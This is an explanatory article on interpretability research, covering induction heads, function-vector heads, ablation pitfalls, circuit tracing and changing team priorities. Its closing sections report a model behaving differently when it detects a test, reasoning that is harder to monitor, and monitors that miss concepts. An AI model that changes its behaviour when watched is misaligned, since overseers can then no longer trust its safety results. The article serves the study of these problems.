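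A recent experiment also supports the argument from timing. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced what each head does in a particular text with its average behaviour for the tokens involved. Early in training, this made no difference to the loss of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights, but it began to raise the loss around the time that induction appeared. All three models therefore start to depend on the particular context at about that point, though induction heads may not be the only components responsible.

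### Heads that encode the task

Literal copying cannot produce every answer a model learns from its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the right continuation is "slow", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In 2023 and 2024, groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd found that models store a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's computation makes the model perform the task without examples.

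Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors. They found the second kind as follows:

1. They averaged a head's output over many prompts that contained correct examples of a task.
2. They shuffled the answers in those examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task.
3. They inserted the average output while the model processed a shuffled prompt, and measured how far its prediction moved towards the right answer.

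One study compared the top 2% of attention heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models the two groups had no head in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But in most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing a large batch of induction heads can therefore remove heads that also carry information about the task.

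To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-scoring induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Without this precaution, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With it, in models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally, which may partly explain why earlier work on small models favoured induction heads.

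Yin and Steinhardt got a different result when they used the measure Olsson and colleagues had chosen in 2022, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, this measure depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had chosen it because it was more general than performance on particular tasks, and they expected the two to be correlated on average. These results suggest that different heads contribute to the loss difference and to task performance.

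However, the comparison is a little uneven. Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads for their measured effect on tasks with examples, and induction heads for where they attend in random text. The first criterion is bound to favour heads that matter for such tasks. Using different tasks for selection and testing prevents the heads from being chosen for one particular task but does not remove this advantage. Protecting the function-vector heads also means that the measured contribution of induction heads excludes heads that do both jobs.

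### The case for induction heads

Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova (2025) defended the older view with ablations. Removing a small share of the strongest induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks and also reduced it on ordinary language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reply that such experiments did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so losing those heads may have caused part of the drop.

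Yin and Steinhardt also found evidence that induction heads may matter during training. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as the new function developed. They never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, a model might need induction heads while it is learning, even if the finished model can do without them. Ablating heads after training cannot test this. A test would have to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appeared.

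*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimated how much each training sample influenced the induction heads in four Pythia models, which had 14 million to 160 million weights. The researchers then retrained the models after removing or duplicating up to 10% of the samples. The heads formed later when the most influential samples were removed and earlier when they were duplicated. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. The models' ability to use earlier text rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

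This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers caused the change. But the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML files and meaningless strings. Training on more repetitive text could also improve a model's use of earlier text through other components, and the researchers acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible. They also measured the outcome as a difference in loss between early and late tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much induction heads help a large model learn a task from examples.

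### Giving a model more practice at copying

If induction heads drive learning from examples, a model trained to copy more should learn better from examples. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. They trained one version of each model only on natural text, and another on natural text plus short snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. Early in training there was about one snippet for every two natural texts, and the share of snippets fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions used snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or a mix of both kinds. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some of the natural text.

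The snippets brought no consistent benefit. On 14 standard tests with examples in the prompt, the largest natural-text model averaged 24.2% and the best of the others 24.3%. Scores this low are weak evidence either way, since guessing would score about as high on many multiple-choice tests. On 19 simpler tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, such as capitalising a word, the versions did about equally well at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly the best at the largest. It also predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 14.1 compared with 14.9.

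Sabry and Belz conclude that training on their copying snippets reliably strengthened induction heads without making models better at learning from examples. Their measurements show stronger induction heads only at the two smaller model sizes, where the heads appeared two or three layers earlier. At the largest size, the natural-text model had stronger early peaks, and 12 of its selected heads had a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the model trained on the snippets. The natural-text model also did best on the simpler tasks, as would be expected if induction heads help models learn from examples.

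They also removed the strongest induction heads from each layer and compared the result with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows how the score on the simpler tasks changed.

| Model size | Natural text only: induction heads removed | Natural text only: random heads removed | With copying practice: induction heads removed | With copying practice: random heads removed |
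|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in every comparison, and the harm was greatest in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on copying created spare heads, so removing the strongest ones mattered less. A high induction score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on a head.

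The size of these effects is uncertain. Removing random heads improved the smallest natural-text model by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. Sabry and Belz selected at least one head from every layer, or 4% to 8% of all heads in these models, even though some layers may contain no real induction head. They also did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so their results are compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt, who saw a similar loss until they excluded those heads.

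### Why ablation is hard to interpret

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces much of the difficulty to the assumption that removing one head has the same effect whatever the other heads do. This assumption often fails because all heads write to the same residual stream, and later heads read what earlier ones wrote.

Switching off a head can understate its effect. Suppose an induction head adds 3 to the log-odds of "Curie" against another name, which multiplies the odds by about 20. If a researcher switches it off and a later head that reads the same stream compensates by adding 2 more than before, the log-odds fall by only 1, as if the induction head had multiplied the odds by about 2.7. Redundant heads cause the same problem even when no later head compensates, as they did in Singh and colleagues' small models.

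Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Setting the head's output to zero may give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, and some of the drop in performance then comes from that unfamiliar input. Replacing the output with its average reduces this risk. Yin and Steinhardt did this and got similar results with other methods.

Attention patterns also don't reliably show how important a head is. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study of translation models by Elena Voita and colleagues, in which some heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important when removed. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average attention but were essential. In the same year, Paul Michel and colleagues found that most of the 144 heads in BERT, an early transformer, could be removed one at a time with little effect. Many of these heads may have others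 that can do the same job, so the result does not show that most heads do nothing.

A score is more convincing after someone has tested it by intervention. Adler and colleagues, for example, used a single pass through the model to rank heads by how far their behaviour in a context departs from their average. They then inserted the top heads' outputs into other prompts. These outputs transferred a task about as well as outputs from heads chosen by the slower method of intervening on each head.

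### What traced circuits cover in large models

Attention heads and neurons are often too coarse as units of explanation, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now often break a model's internal vectors into learned features, which are directions that are each active on only a few inputs and often seem to have a single meaning. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few active features.

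Circuit Tracer, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, links such features into a graph for one prompt. It replaces the model's feed-forward layers with an approximation built from features, then calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and the output. For "The capital of France is", a graph might lead from features for "capital" and "France" to one that raises the logit of "Paris".

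Barez and colleagues describe several limits of this method. The approximation can miss part of the original model's computation or include steps that the model does not use. Each graph covers one prompt and needs heavy pruning before a person can read it. Training the approximation for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU hours. Many recent models also route each token through a few of many small networks, called experts, and changing one vector can change which experts later layers use.

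Circuit Tracer also holds the attention patterns fixed. In a text where "Marie" appears again after "Marie Curie", it could show that information about "Curie" moved to the second "Marie" and raised the logit for "Curie". It would not show why the head attended to "Curie", so it would leave out the matching step that makes an induction head work.

Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no source for this range. It applies to behaviours that researchers chose to study, often because they looked tractable, so it isn't the share of a whole model that researchers understand. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that share. Barez and colleagues add that many behaviours remain unexplained, and that it is unclear how much information a human-readable account leaves out.

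Even a careful explanation of a much simpler network can be incomplete. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The next year Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them.

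### Full explanation or useful parts

Some researchers still aim to explain everything a model computes. According to a summary by Barez and colleagues, Leo Gao argued in 2025 that only a complete explanation could guarantee that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because a partial one cannot rule out a mechanism in the part nobody has examined. Gao accepts that present tools fall far short, and proposes to measure progress with loose tests first and stricter ones later. One strict test removes everything except the circuit and requires the model to perform as well as before.

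There are two reasons to think the goal is reachable. First, Elhage and colleagues used the weights of a small model to derive a rule that works on any pair of tokens, which shows that at least some learned computations have a compact description. Second, researchers can train models that are easier to analyze. For instance, models in which most weights are zero have much smaller circuits, although their training can be unstable and is hard to scale up. But five years after Elhage and colleagues' result, researchers still disagree about what induction heads contribute in models with a few billion weights.

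Two leading teams have moved away from full explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it was shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Anthropic's team, which began the work on induction heads, followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

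One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team also investigates actual misbehaviour, and often needs to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Better tools for this need not trace a whole circuit. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens that reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

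Barez and colleagues give an example of how partial understanding of a model can be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, which made its safety results hard to interpret. Without needing a complete account of how the model recognised tests, researchers found a direction in its internal vectors that they could use to suppress this awareness, and then tested the model again.

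Such methods can fail without warning. A direction that works on one set of prompts may stop working on another, and a monitor may miss a concept that the model represents differently in a new setting. Internal methods also don't always add much to ordinary testing. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, automated investigators gained no clear advantage from a tool that describes a model's internal vectors in words.

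Barez and colleagues recommend using these methods alongside behavioural tests and stating exactly what each analysis covered. For example, a team that finds no mechanism for deception in the most influential tenth of a circuit graph should report only that, and should not claim that the model has no such mechanism.
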